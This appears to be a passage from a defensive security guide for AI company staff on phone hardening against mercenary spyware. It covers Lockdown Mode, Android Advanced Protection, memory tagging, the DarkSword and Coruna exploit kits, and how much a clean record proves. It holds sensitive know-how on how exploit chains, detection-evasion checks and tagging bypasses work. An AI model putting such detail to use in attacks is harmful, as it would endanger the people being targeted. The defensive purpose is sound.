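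Phones can also switch to unencrypted texts without the owner noticing. On an iPhone, turning off "Send as Text Message" prevents this when iMessage is unavailable. Android users should check that RCS, the successor to SMS, is encrypting the conversation.

Calls through an encrypted app also stay out of the operator's call records, which were among the data the Chinese hackers stole. The app's provider may keep its own record of who contacts whom, so CISA advises checking what the provider collects. These precautions protect the number and the conversations, but an exploit sent to that number can still reach the phone.

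### Services for individuals

The UK offers the most support. According to the UK government's *What to do if you think you are the victim of transnational repression*, the NCSC will notify people who register their personal accounts with it if it learns of an incident affecting them. They also get extra protection from companies such as Google and Microsoft.

A second NCSC service, Personal Internet Protection, filters the phone's DNS lookups, the requests that turn a website's name into a numerical address. It blocks the phone from connecting to domains listed as malicious. The Record reported that the list draws on secret intelligence and includes servers that control spyware. The service could cut an implant off from its operator, but only if the NCSC already knows about the server. An implant that connects directly to a numerical address would avoid the filter.

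It is unclear whether AI company staff qualify. The UK government page offers both services to people who fear harassment by a foreign state and lists no eligible professions. An employee in London with access to unreleased models fits the NCSC's broader definition of a high-risk individual, so applying is worthwhile. There seems to be no public evidence that the NCSC has accepted or refused anyone from an AI company. The company can't join the related service for organisations, because NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence services* limits it to the public sector and some social housing providers.

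Before applying for the NCSC's DNS filter, employees should know that the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and that a DNS service can see which domains a phone looks up. Some staff, particularly those from other countries, may not want a GCHQ service to have that information. They may also have to choose between the filter and the commercial encrypted DNS services that CISA recommends, since a phone normally uses one DNS service at a time.

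In France, ANSSI (2025) asks anyone who receives a warning of a possible compromise to contact CERT-FR, its incident response team. CERT-FR (2025) later added a notice for people who received the warnings Apple sent on 13 August 2026. Neither request is limited to particular jobs, so staff in a Paris office can use CERT-FR's help.

The US agencies accept incident reports, but they seem to have no equivalent of the UK's account registration. CISA instead directs Gmail users to Google's Advanced Protection Program, which is open to ordinary account holders. The program protects the Google account and is separate from Android's similarly named hardened mode.

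### A baseline for the three tiers

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who follow any of these lists get infected less often. In the table below, "evidence" means that the measure blocks a documented kind of attack or that an agency has tested it. "Judgement" means that an agency's advice or ordinary reasoning supports it, without a public test.

| Measure | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | Basis |
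|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Automatic | Automatic, with a weekly check | As tier 2, plus a message from the security team about urgent fixes | Evidence |
| Hardened mode | Optional | Try it for two weeks and keep it unless it blocks something essential | On | Evidence, but limited |
| Login to important accounts | Passkey | Passkey or security key | Two security keys, one as a spare; weaker methods off | Evidence, against phishing |
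| SMS login codes | Off for email and work | Off wherever possible | Off wherever possible | Evidence |
| PIN on the mobile account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Judgement |
| Private messages and calls | Encrypted app | Encrypted app, with disappearing messages | As tier 2 | Evidence for encryption; judgement for deletion |
| Messaging accounts | Never share codes or recovery keys | Also check linked devices monthly | Also check linked devices weekly | Evidence for the threat; judgement for how often to check |
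| Phone model | Still receives security updates | Receives them at least monthly | Recent model | Judgement |
| Restarts | Weekly | Weekly | Weekly or more often | Judgement |
| VPN | No personal VPN | Company VPN on public Wi-Fi | Company VPN on public Wi-Fi | Judgement |
| App permissions | Review once | Review twice a year | Review every three months | Judgement |
| Ad blocking | Optional | Recommended | Yes | Judgement |
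| Government services | After a warning | Apply where available | Apply where available | Judgement |

The case for updates is the strongest, because neither DarkSword nor Coruna works on an up-to-date iPhone. The evidence for hardened modes includes an ANSSI test that, according to Cyberwarzone, confirmed that Lockdown Mode makes iPhones harder to compromise. App permissions matter less here than their place in official advice might suggest, because they restrict ordinary apps but can be ignored by an implant that controls the kernel.

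A company can't simply impose this list on phones it doesn't own, but it can make the list easier to follow. It could buy the security keys, pay for a new phone when the old one stops receiving updates, and offer each person in tier 1 an hour with someone to help change the settings. NCSC New Zealand's *Checklist for high-profile individuals* splits the work on accounts into stages, starting with a list of the person's accounts and devices. To protect against spyware, the first session should also cover updates and the hardened mode, even if that means setting up the password manager later.

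## Choosing a phone and turning on its hardened mode

A hardened mode switches off or restricts features so that outsiders can reach fewer of the flaws in a phone's software, though it doesn't repair them. Apple's Lockdown Mode mainly limits what strangers can send to an iPhone. Android's Advanced Protection also protects against theft, scams and harmful apps, but it puts fewer limits on incoming messages. The choice of phone also matters, because some of the best protection against exploits depends on the chip, so no setting can add it to an older model.

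### What Lockdown Mode restricts

Lockdown Mode blocks most attachments in Apple's Messages app, other than certain images, videos and audio files, according to Apple's *Lockdown Mode support*. Each type of file needs its own software to open it, so blocking a type keeps attackers from reaching flaws in that software through a message. An exploit hidden in a permitted image could still work. Lockdown Mode also disables links and link previews in Messages, so a one-click attack works only if the target copies the address into a browser.

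Apple does not list any Lockdown Mode limit on attachments in WhatsApp or Signal, so the mode's attachment restriction would not have blocked the PDF that reached Francesco Gaetano Caltagirone through a WhatsApp group.

In Lockdown Mode, the iPhone blocks a FaceTime call unless the owner has called that person in the past 30 days. The original rule allowed calls from anyone the owner had ever called, according to Access Now's *Information about Apple Lockdown Mode*. Invitations to Apple services, such as one to manage a home in the Home app, must come from someone the owner has previously invited. Pegasus infected Stelios Kouloglou's iPhone through HomeKit, the system behind that app, so this rule blocks at least part of a route that attackers have used. Ordinary phone calls and plain text messages still arrive.

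Lockdown Mode's most important change to web browsing is in how Safari runs JavaScript. Safari normally speeds up a page's JavaScript by translating it into the processor's own instructions while the page is open, which is called just-in-time (JIT) compilation. To save time, the compiler makes assumptions about the data the code will handle. If an attacker can make one of those assumptions false, the page may be able to read or change memory it should never touch. Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode* confirms that the mode disables JIT compilation. This makes it harder for an attacker to start running code on the phone, although the rest of the browser engine can still contain flaws. Pages may load more slowly, and some lose their fonts or images.

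Lockdown Mode also restricts physical and network connections. The owner must unlock the iPhone before it will connect to a computer or accessory, which hinders someone who has taken the phone but doesn't know the passcode. The phone stops joining insecure Wi-Fi networks automatically and no longer uses 2G networks, which a nearby attacker can imitate because they don't have to prove their identity to the phone. Apple doesn't list 3G among the restrictions, but 3G networks do have to prove their identity. These restrictions don't stop a genuine mobile operator from inserting an infection link into the owner's browsing.

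The last restriction is on configuration profiles, files that change many settings at once and can send a phone's traffic through someone else's server. Lockdown Mode blocks new profiles because an attacker might trick the owner into installing one. Employers also use profiles to manage phones, so a phone in Lockdown Mode can't enrol in mobile device management (MDM). A phone that enrolled earlier stays managed, and the administrator can still add and remove profiles. A company that wants both MDM and Lockdown Mode should enrol the phone first, or the employee will have to turn Lockdown Mode off, enrol and turn it on again.

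### Exclusions and linked devices

If Lockdown Mode breaks a website or an app, the phone's owner can exclude it from the web restrictions and leave the rest of the mode on. The digital rights group EFF warns that an excluded site or app works normally, with the usual risks. Excluding a site can be risky even if its owner is trustworthy. DarkSword reached some phones through genuine websites, and excluding one of those sites would have restored features that the exploit might need. Excluding an app could be riskier than excluding a single site if the app also displays advertisements or pages from elsewhere.

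Owners have to turn on Lockdown Mode separately on each iPhone, iPad and Mac, although Apple prompts them to do so on other devices that use the same account. Turning it on for an iPhone also turns it on for a paired Apple Watch running watchOS 10 or later. An employee's other devices may receive the same messages as the iPhone, so protecting the iPhone but not a personal Mac may leave a copy of those conversations on a device that attackers have more ways to break into.

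### What Advanced Protection restricts

Google introduced Advanced Protection with Android 16 in 2025. According to Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android*, the mode blocks apps from unknown sources and updates to any such apps already on the phone. This works well against spyware that poses as an ordinary app, such as ClayRat. An exploit chain that arrives through a browser or message doesn't need the owner to install an app, so the block does little against it.

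Advanced Protection also limits accessibility services to verified tools. These services read the screen or press buttons for people with disabilities, and a malicious app can abuse the same powers to read messages.

Like Lockdown Mode, Advanced Protection makes it harder for a web page to run an exploit. It turns off WebGPU, which gives websites access to advanced graphics functions, and Chrome's JavaScript optimiser, which does much the same job as Safari's JIT compiler. It is much less strict than Lockdown Mode about messages. Google Messages warns about links from unknown senders and looks for spam and scams, but Google lists no general block on attachments. The mode also requires Scam Detection, which monitors notifications from supported chat apps. Staff who discuss confidential matters in those apps may want to find out how Scam Detection handles the text before they turn the mode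 on.

Two measures protect against someone with physical access to the phone. When the phone is locked, USB protection limits a new connection to charging. The phone also restarts after 72 hours without being unlocked, which makes its data unreadable until the owner enters the PIN or password. A phone in daily use is rarely left locked that long, so the restart will rarely interrupt remote spyware. iPhones have had a similar restart since iOS 18.1, and MacTechNews' *Bericht* relays a report that the forensics company Magnet found a way to prevent it.

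Intrusion logging stores encrypted records of sensitive system events in the owner's Google account, where a forensic examiner can later use them even if spyware has deleted its traces from the phone. It doesn't block spyware. Google developed it with organisations including Amnesty International and Reporters Without Borders and released it in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches Android Spyware Forensics Tool for High-Risk Users*.

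Until recently, users had to accept nearly all of Android's hardened mode or none of it. On 1 December 2026, Google moved intrusion logging, USB protection and the block on automatic Wi-Fi reconnection into a new group of optional "expert features". Lee and Farafonova (2026) explain in *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* that the main switch has worked well against common threats, while the expert features are for people who face more targeted attacks. Those people include anyone at risk from mercenary spyware, so turning on the main switch alone is no longer enough for them.

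EFF's review, *Google's Advanced Protection Arrives on Android*, also found that some features work only on certain devices or on phones from certain manufacturers. At the launch in 2025, Android Authority listed USB protection as coming later, and only to select devices. A Samsung and a Pixel that both show Advanced Protection as "on" may therefore have different defences. A security team should check which features each model has, not just ask staff whether the mode is on.

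Google's Advanced Protection Program for accounts makes it harder for an attacker to log in as the owner, for example after stealing a password. According to Bayton, a guide to managing Android devices, the phone's hardened mode doesn't require the program. Google puts both on the same settings page, as "Device protection" and "Account protection". Staff should turn on both, because an attacker could use an exploit against the phone or log in to the account from another device.

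The table shows which stage of an attack each measure affects.

| Stage | Lockdown Mode | Advanced Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery by message | Blocks most attachments and disables links in Messages | Warns about links from unknown senders |
| Delivery by call or invitation | Blocks FaceTime calls and invitations from people the owner hasn't contacted | Screens phone calls for spam in some regions |
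| Delivery through a network | Turns off 2G and stops automatic joining of insecure Wi-Fi | Turns off 2G; the Wi-Fi measure is optional |
| Delivery by cable | Requires the owner to unlock the phone | Allows only charging while the phone is locked (optional) |
| Delivery by a false app or profile | Blocks new configuration profiles | Blocks apps from unknown sources |
| First code on the phone | Turns off JIT compilation | Turns off Chrome's JavaScript optimiser and WebGPU; adds memory tagging on some phones |
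| Escape from the sandbox and control of the kernel | Little direct effect | Memory tagging may help where the phone supports it |
| After infection | No effect | Keeps a record outside the phone (optional) |

Both modes protect mostly against the early stages of an exploit chain. They can do little about an implant that already controls the kernel, so turning one on does not clean an infected phone.

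### How memory tagging stops an exploit

Many exploits make a program read or write the wrong part of the phone's memory. Memory tagging is a check in the processor that can catch this as it happens. The system gives each block of memory a tag, and gives the same tag to the pointer, the value a program uses to find the block. The processor allows access only if the tags match.

Suppose a messaging app sets aside a block for a sender's name. The block and its pointer both have tag 5, and the next block has tag 9. An attacker sends a name that is too long for the block, and a flaw in the app makes it keep writing past the end. When the app tries to write to the next block, the processor compares 5 with 9 and prevents the write, and the system stops the app. Without tags, the attacker's text would have overwritten the contents of the second block.

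Tags also catch programs that use old pointers. If the app finishes with the first block, the system can change that block's tag to 12 and reuse the memory for something else. The old pointer still has tag 5, so it no longer works.

Tags are only four bits long, which allows 16 values. An attacker who guesses a random tag has about a 1 in 16 chance of being right, and an exploit that needs two independent guesses has about a 1 in 256 chance. A wrong guess crashes the program and leaves a log entry that might expose the attack. An attacker who learns the tag beforehand avoids these risks, so a good design also has to keep tags secret.

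Apple's version, Memory Integrity Enforcement, arrived with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how it combines tags with software that keeps different types of data in separate regions of memory. It is always on, even without Lockdown Mode, and covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes. Apple's attack team tried to adapt earlier spyware chains to get past it but could not rebuild any of them, even by replacing the blocked flaws with new ones. This result is encouraging, though Apple was testing its own product.

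Pixel phones had memory tagging before iPhones did. Advanced Protection turns it on for supported apps, and Google warns that it may slow the phone down. Apple criticises the Pixel version because researchers found a way to learn the tags. Processors save time by starting on instructions before it is clear whether they will be needed, and small timing differences can reveal a tag even if the processor discards the work. The researchers used this to get around tagging in Chrome and in the Linux kernel, which Android uses. Apple competes with Google, but its criticism rests on published research by others. The criticism dates from 2025 and may not apply equally to newer Pixels.

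Tagging can't catch every error. If one block of memory contains both a name and a setting that gives the user extra powers, a long name can overwrite the setting without crossing into another block. Apple acknowledges that such flaws remain but calls them extremely rare. Tagging also doesn't help if an attacker gets a program to misuse powers it legitimately has, because no pointer goes to the wrong place. Developers of messengers and other apps also have to adopt Apple's protection for their own code.

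Researchers have since got past Apple's protection. In May 2026 the security research team Calif published an attack on the kernel of a Mac with the same defence. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that researchers also bypassed it on an iPhone, and that Apple responded with an update. In November, Calif took over an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode with a PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's file-sharing system for nearby devices. The phone's owner had to accept the file, and AirDrop normally takes files only from contacts. These demonstrations show that a skilled team can defeat the protection, but they provide little evidence of how well it works against spyware vendors.

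The November attack gives a reason to use Lockdown Mode even on a new iPhone. The app that opened the PDF was Preview. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) quotes Stefan Esser, a member of Calif, as saying that memory tagging works in Preview only while Lockdown Mode is on. The mode therefore appears to strengthen some apps as well as switch features off.

### Which phone to buy

For an employee who prefers an iPhone, the iPhone 17 or a later model is the best choice because older models lack memory tagging. Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on security, calls memory tagging the best thing Apple has done for iPhone security in years. Older iPhones that still get updates have other protections, which Apple has added over several generations of chips, according to iVerify's history of iPhone exploits. These include extra defences for the kernel from the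 iPhone 13 onwards.

*Your aging iPhone might be vulnerable to a flaw Apple can't patch* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a hardware flaw in phones with Apple's A12 or A13 chip, such as the iPhone XS and iPhone 11. The flaw lets an attacker take control through the USB port while the phone is starting up, and no update can fix it. The attacker needs the phone itself, so the flaw matters most to people who travel or might have their phone seized, but all tier 1 staff should replace these models.

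Among Android phones, a recent Pixel is the safest default. It has memory tagging, and Google makes both the phone and the operating system, so there is much less doubt about which features work. Other brands can be suitable if the model supports the important security features.

The choice between an iPhone and a Pixel is less clear, and nobody seems to have published comparable infection rates for the two. Lockdown Mode has stricter limits on messages and invitations, which favours the iPhone for someone worried about zero-click attacks. Advanced Protection offers intrusion logging, which may make an attack easier to investigate. Both are good enough that an employee needn't switch to an unfamiliar system, where they might make mistakes with settings or backups.

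GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, is an alternative for staff with technical skill. It runs on Pixel phones and used its own form of memory tagging before Apple did (The Eclectic Light Company, *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?*, 2025). The owner has to install it in place of the original system, and some banking and payment apps may refuse to run on it. A company could support it for volunteers, but it is a poor default for an executive who wants a phone that works without extra effort.

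### Setting up an iPhone

1. Install the latest version of iOS. Apple advises doing this first because newer versions add protections to the mode.
2. If the employee has agreed to MDM, enrol the phone now.
3. Open Settings, then Privacy & Security, then Lockdown Mode, and tap "Turn On Lockdown Mode".
4. Turn the mode on for any iPad or Mac that uses the same Apple account.
5. Make a FaceTime call to each person whose calls need to get through.
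6. Use the phone normally for two weeks before excluding any app or website, unless something essential fails.

### Setting up an Android phone

1. Install all updates and set a screen lock, which Advanced Protection requires.
2. Look for apps that came from outside the phone's app stores, since they will stop receiving updates. Replace them with versions from a store, or remove them.
3. Open Settings, then Security & privacy, then Advanced Protection, and turn on Device protection. Restart the phone if it asks.
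4. In the same menu, turn on USB protection, intrusion logging and the Wi-Fi measure. On phones with the December 2026 release of Android 17, these are under "Expert features". On earlier versions, the phone may offer intrusion logging during setup.
5. Choose the Google account that will store the logs, and turn on Account protection for it.

Android also shows which apps can check whether Device protection is on. A company could in principle build this check into its own app to confirm that staff use the mode, without having to manage their phones.

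### What breaks, and how to keep the mode on

Staff are likely to turn off a hardened mode, and lose its protection, the first time it interferes with something they want to do. There seem to be no public figures on how often this happens. A security team can prevent some of this by warning staff about the likely problems and giving them a smaller step to try before they turn the mode off.

| Phone | What stops working | What to try first |
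|---|---|---|
| iPhone | A website has no images or doesn't load | Open it on a laptop; exclude the site only if the employee needs it on the phone |
| iPhone | FaceTime calls from relatives don't arrive | Call them at least once every 30 days |
| iPhone | Shared photo albums disappear | View them on a family device that has no work accounts |
| iPhone | The employer can't enrol the phone in MDM | Turn the mode off for the enrolment only |
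| Android | An app from outside the app stores won't install or update | Use a separate phone for it |
| Android | There is no signal where only 2G is available | Use Wi-Fi, or pause the mode briefly |
| Android | The phone no longer unlocks when the owner's watch is nearby | Use a fingerprint or PIN |

AI companies may run into the app problem more often than most employers, because their engineers sometimes test unreleased versions of the company's app. The company should give these engineers a separate test phone so they don't have to weaken the protection on the one they carry everywhere.

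Since December, Android users have also been able to pause Advanced Protection for three hours, after which it turns back on. *Android 17 now lets you customize Advanced Protection and pause it* (Keverenge, 2026) describes this as part of Google's response to complaints about the all-or-nothing design. Pausing the mode is better than switching it off and forgetting about it, but an attacker may also take advantage of the pause. If a stranger's message asks the owner to pause protection to open a file or install an app, the owner should refuse and tell the security team.

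## Judging whether hardened modes stop infections

There seems to be no public report of mercenary spyware infecting an iPhone while Lockdown Mode was on, and the mode appears to have blocked several real attacks. This is good evidence that Lockdown Mode helps, but it doesn't show how often the mode would fail against a determined attacker. There is hardly any evidence on whether Android's Advanced Protection stops infections.

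### Apple's claim

In March 2026 Apple told TechCrunch that it was "not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attacks" on a device in Lockdown Mode, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026). That headline goes further than Apple's statement, which covers only successful attacks that Apple knows about, and only mercenary spyware, not tools that government agencies build for themselves. heise's *Apple* adds that the company was then warning owners of iPhones with old software about attacks, which gave it a reason to reassure customers.

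Still, Apple is in a good position to know, because it detects enough spyware attacks to send threat notifications. A researcher could also prove it wrong by finding a single infected phone.

Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who runs Amnesty International's security lab, said that he and his colleagues had also seen no evidence of such an infection. Citizen Lab has documented many successful attacks on iPhones, but none that got past Lockdown Mode. These three checks are not fully independent, because both groups mostly examine the phones of journalists, activists and politicians, and Citizen Lab passes what it finds to Apple. All three would miss an attack on an engineer's phone if it left no trace that anyone knew to look for.

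### The attacks of 2022 and 2023

The most direct evidence comes from PWNYOURHOME, a zero-click exploit that NSO's customers used from October 2022. Citizen Lab's *Triple Threat* (2023) describes a two-step attack, first through HomeKit and then through images sent over iMessage. The attack worked even if the owner had never set up a home in HomeKit.

For a short time, phones in Lockdown Mode displayed a notification when someone tried the PWNYOURHOME attack, saying that the mode had prevented access to the Home app, according to TechRadar. Citizen Lab found no phone in Lockdown Mode that the attack had infected.

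Then the notifications stopped, although Citizen Lab saw no sign that NSO had stopped using the exploit. Citizen Lab suggested that NSO might have learned to recognise phones in Lockdown Mode, and then either left them alone or found a way to attack them without setting off the notification. The lack of known infections is only weak evidence that NSO left them alone, because Pegasus had also become better at deleting log entries.

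Citizen Lab also found no PWNYOURHOME infections on iOS 16.1 or later, with or without Lockdown Mode, and suspected that Apple had fixed or weakened the exploit by then. Apple released iOS 16.1 in the same month as the first known attacks, so on a phone kept up to date, Lockdown Mode may have made a difference for only a few weeks.

Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) describes another Pegasus exploit, which researchers found on the phone of someone who worked for a Washington-based civil society organisation. It used iMessage attachments containing malicious images, and could infect the latest version of iOS at the time without any action from the owner. Citizen Lab and Apple's security engineers concluded that Lockdown Mode blocks the attack. They don't describe a phone in Lockdown Mode that received it, so their conclusion is a judgement about how the exploit works. It is probably reliable,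 since the exploit needs the phone to process an attachment and Lockdown Mode blocks most attachments.

The third case involves Ahmed Eltantawy, a former Egyptian member of parliament who had announced he would run for president. Citizen Lab's *PREDATOR IN THE WIRES* (2023) found that someone tried repeatedly to infect his iPhone with Predator between May and September 2023. Some attempts used links in text messages and WhatsApp. In August and September, equipment on the Egyptian network also redirected his phone to an infection page when he opened certain unencrypted websites. Citizen Lab attributes the redirection to the Egyptian government with high confidence.

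According to SecurityWeek, Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab said the researchers saw no evidence of a successful hack and noted that the phone was in Lockdown Mode. Citizen Lab and Apple again judged that the mode blocks the exploit chain. MacRumors calls this a confirmed block, which slightly overstates the published evidence, because nobody has described what happened on the phone when the exploit arrived.

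Eltantawy's history offers a rough comparison. In September 2021, before Lockdown Mode existed, Predator infected his phone about two and a half minutes after he read a text message containing a link. But he may also have become more careful by 2023. He didn't open a WhatsApp conversation containing two Predator links. The network redirection is better evidence for Lockdown Mode because it didn't depend on him spotting anything suspicious.

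### Why Coruna quits

Google Threat Intelligence Group collected a few hundred samples of Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit that spread from a surveillance vendor's customer to a suspected Russian espionage group and Chinese criminals. The samples contained five complete exploit chains for iPhones running iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1, with 23 exploits in total.

The three groups chose their victims differently. The vendor's customer used the kit in highly targeted attacks. The suspected Russian group hid it on many Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and local services, but delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area. The criminals wanted as many victims as possible, and one of their fake financial websites showed a pop-up encouraging visitors to return on an Apple device. Their implant searched for cryptocurrency wallets and for notes containing phrases such as "bank account".

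In one case the criminals used a debugging version of the kit, which revealed the kit's name and left all of its exploits readable. iVerify had found the kit independently and published its analysis on the same day as Google, according to SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks*.

The iOS exploit kit Coruna quits if it finds that the phone is in Lockdown Mode. MacRumors' *This iOS Exploit Kit Has 23 Attacks* (2026) says in its headline that the mode "stops it cold". That is true in practice for the phone's owner, but the exploits might have worked if the kit had tried them.

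One possibility is that Coruna's exploits would have failed, since Coruna begins by attacking Safari's browser engine, parts of which Lockdown Mode turns off. The other possibility is that the developers didn't want to take the risk of discovery. A failed exploit can crash the browser and leave a log, and people who use Lockdown Mode are more likely than most to have their phones examined. If an examiner recovers the exploit and sends it to Apple, Apple can release a fix that makes it worthless. Citizen Lab notes that exploit chains for phones can reportedly sell for millions of dollars.

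Coruna also quits when the visitor is using private browsing. Private browsing mainly stops Safari from keeping a record of the visit and, unlike Lockdown Mode, doesn't turn off JIT compilation. It might interfere with how the kit identifies phones, but it isn't an obvious obstacle to the exploits. This makes it more likely that the developers were avoiding cautious people, although Google doesn't say why they added either check.

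How well a deterrent works depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal looking for cryptocurrency can wait for the next visitor. A government that wants one particular engineer's phone can't settle for a stranger's, so it may decide that the phone is worth risking an expensive exploit, or it may attack a colleague who has left Lockdown Mode off. A company therefore gets more from the mode if everyone in tier 1 uses it, including assistants and partners.

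### The November demonstration

Apple's claim concerns real spyware attacks, so the attack Calif demonstrated on 3 November 2026 doesn't contradict it. But Adorno (2026), in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, calls the demonstration the first confirmation that the mode can be fooled. An earlier case may date from October. Rechsteiner reports that, according to Stefan Esser of Calif, an iPhone attack the team showed at a Paris conference that month also worked in Lockdown Mode, although the video didn't show this. Calif's post about the conference, *iPhone* (2026), includes demonstrations involving Signal and iMessage.

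In the November video, Calif's attack is still active after the phone's owner installs iOS 27.2. According to Esser, the attack survived because of a flaw in a part of the system that the update didn't change, and Calif hadn't yet given Apple the details. It is unclear whether the attack can infect a phone that already runs iOS 27.2.

By 8 November Calif had published only the video. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) reports the website MacTrast's objection that such videos are easy to fake and that Calif might have taken over the phone before recording began. Calif's published attack on a Mac with the same memory protection makes a hoax unlikely, but outsiders can't yet tell how reliable the iPhone attack is.

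Esser dismisses statements like Apple's as mostly marketing. He says Lockdown Mode can only switch off functions, strengthen protections and turn zero-click exploits into one-click exploits. That last effect matters more than he suggests, because an attack that needs a click gives the target a chance to refuse and to pass the link or file to an examiner.

His team's methods are more worrying for the future. Calif said in a talk that access to an unreleased OpenAI cybersecurity model let it take just a few hours to build attacks that needed at most one click. If spyware vendors get similar tools, replacing a lost exploit will cost them less, so they will have less reason to avoid phones in Lockdown Mode. Apple can also use AI to find flaws, so it isn't clear who will gain more. But most of Lockdown Mode's clean record comes from years when exploits were harder to build.

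### How much a clean record can prove

Apple doesn't seem to have published how many people use Lockdown Mode, and nobody knows how often attackers have tried to infect those users' phones. Without these numbers, researchers can't calculate the mode's failure rate.

Suppose that attackers have tried 30 times to infect phones in Lockdown Mode, and that researchers would have noticed every success. They have noticed none. If each attack had the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of 30 failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

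(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

So 30 failures would be surprising if more than about 10% of attacks worked, but not if 5% did. If researchers would detect only half of the successful attacks, the chance that an attack leads to a known infection is *p*/2, and the upper limit doubles to about 19%. The table gives the limit for other assumptions.

| Attacks, with no known success | Researchers detect every success | They detect half | They detect one in ten |
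|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | No useful limit |
| 30 | 10% | 19% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |

The right-hand column may be more accurate than it looks. Few people ever have their phones examined, and a developer skilled enough to defeat Lockdown Mode would probably also be good at removing traces of an infection.

The calculation also treats every attack as a separate test, which is too generous. If Lockdown Mode blocks a particular exploit on one phone, it will probably block it on the thirtieth. Counting exploits may be more sensible. With three independent tests (PWNYOURHOME, BLASTPASS and the Predator chain), the upper limit would be 63%, even if researchers noticed every success.

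Even a low upper limit on the success rate of attacks against phones in Lockdown Mode doesn't show how much the mode helps unless we also know the rate for ordinary iPhones. If half of attacks on ordinary iPhones succeed, a limit of 10% would mean that Lockdown Mode cuts the success rate by at least a factor of five, but if only 10% succeed, the mode might have no effect. There seems to be no public estimate of the rate for ordinary iPhones.

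People who turn on Lockdown Mode also differ from those who don't. They probably install updates sooner and open fewer strange links, which would keep their infection rate down even if the mode did nothing. But many turn it on because they expect an attack, so they may be targeted more often, and researchers may be more likely to check their phones. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

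Government agencies that use their own exploits may rarely appear in the record, although they do come to light when they attack through public websites. In November 2026 the security firm Sekoia described a campaign that it attributed with moderate to high confidence to a group that researchers widely link to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The group altered or copied websites in four countries and used flaws that, according to Sekoia, Apple and Google had already fixed. A single attack with a new exploit on someone whose phone is never examined would be much harder to discover. An AI company that worries about foreign intelligence services should therefore give Apple's statement less weight than a newspaper would.

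Lockdown Mode's restrictions are a stronger reason for tier 1 staff to turn it on than the lack of known infections, which is weak statistical evidence. BLASTPASS arrived as an attachment and PWNYOURHOME as data from a stranger's HomeKit account, and Lockdown Mode restricts both. A future exploit that uses either route would have to overcome the same restrictions.

### A phone that only appears to be protected

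In December 2023 the security company Jamf demonstrated that malware already on an iPhone can fake Lockdown Mode. When the owner turned the mode on, the phone displayed the usual signs, but the restrictions didn't take effect. The trick doesn't help an attacker break into a protected phone. Apple had already made the trick harder by moving part of the mode into the kernel, but an implant that controls the kernel might still be able to interfere with the mode.

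An employee who suspects an infection therefore shouldn't be reassured by the "on" label in Settings. Examiners who find spyware on a phone that appears to be in Lockdown Mode also have to work out whether the mode was really on when the infection happened before they count the case as a failure of Lockdown Mode.

### The evidence for Android

There seems to be no published case of Google's Advanced Protection stopping mercenary spyware or failing to stop it, and Google doesn't appear to have made a claim like Apple's. The lack of known failures is even weaker evidence that the mode works than it is for Apple's Lockdown Mode, because Advanced Protection came out three years later and no research group has reported looking for failures.

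A useful test would check whether a hardened mode itself blocks the flaws attackers use, such as those in the campaign Sekoia reported. The attackers targeted Android phones through one flaw in older versions of Chrome and another in the driver for Qualcomm's graphics chips. Advanced Protection turns off Chrome's JavaScript optimiser, a common source of such browser flaws, but it is unclear whether the first flaw was in it. Recent Pixels don't use Qualcomm's graphics chips, so the second flaw wouldn't have worked on them, with or without Advanced Protection.

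For now, the case for Advanced Protection depends on its design. Its intrusion logging could eventually provide better evidence. If a company turns on this logging for its tier 1 Android users now, an examiner will have logs to analyze after a suspected attack.

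## Updating, restarting and removing ways in

Whether or not they use a hardened mode, staff can make their phones harder to attack by installing updates quickly, restarting often and removing apps and features that strangers can use to reach the phone. Updates help the most. A restart can remove an implant, but it doesn't fix the flaw that let the implant in. Removing an app or feature helps only if the attacker has no other way in.

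### What an update can stop

An update can't fix a flaw that the phone's maker doesn't know about (a zero-day), so an attacker with enough zero-days can infect a fully updated phone. But attackers often save money by combining zero-days with flaws the maker has already fixed. Because an exploit chain fails if any essential step fails, these attacks depend on the target being slow to update.

DarkSword, the iPhone exploit kit that Google and others described in March 2026, is a good example. The table combines Google Threat Intelligence Group's list of the six flaws it exploits with dates from *Inside DarkSword*, iVerify's analysis by Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki.

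| What the flaw let DarkSword do | Zero-day? | First fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Run code in Safari on iOS 18.4 and 18.5 | No | iOS 18.6 (July 2025) |
| Run code in Safari on iOS 18.6 to 18.7 | Yes | iOS 18.7.3 and 26.2 (December 2025) |
| Bypass pointer authentication | Yes | iOS 26.3 (February 2026) |
| Move to Safari's graphics process | Yes | iOS 18.7.3 and 26.2 (December 2025) |
| Move to the media playback service | No | iOS 18.7.2 and 26.1 (November 2025) |
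| Control the kernel | No | iOS 18.7.2 and 26.1 (November 2025) |

An iPhone with iOS 18.7.2 still had all three zero-days, but this chain could not have taken it over because its last two steps no longer worked. This protection may not last, because attackers can replace a broken step. EconoTimes' *Code Analysis Finds DarkSword-PROV2 Paths in Two iOS Ranges* (2026) reports a later variant that can attack iOS 18.6 to 18.7.2 and 26.0 to 26.1. If that is right, its developers must have found a way around the November fixes. But Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Apple mass-alerts users to mercenary spyware* notes that vendors have to rebuild their exploits every time a security update breaks them.

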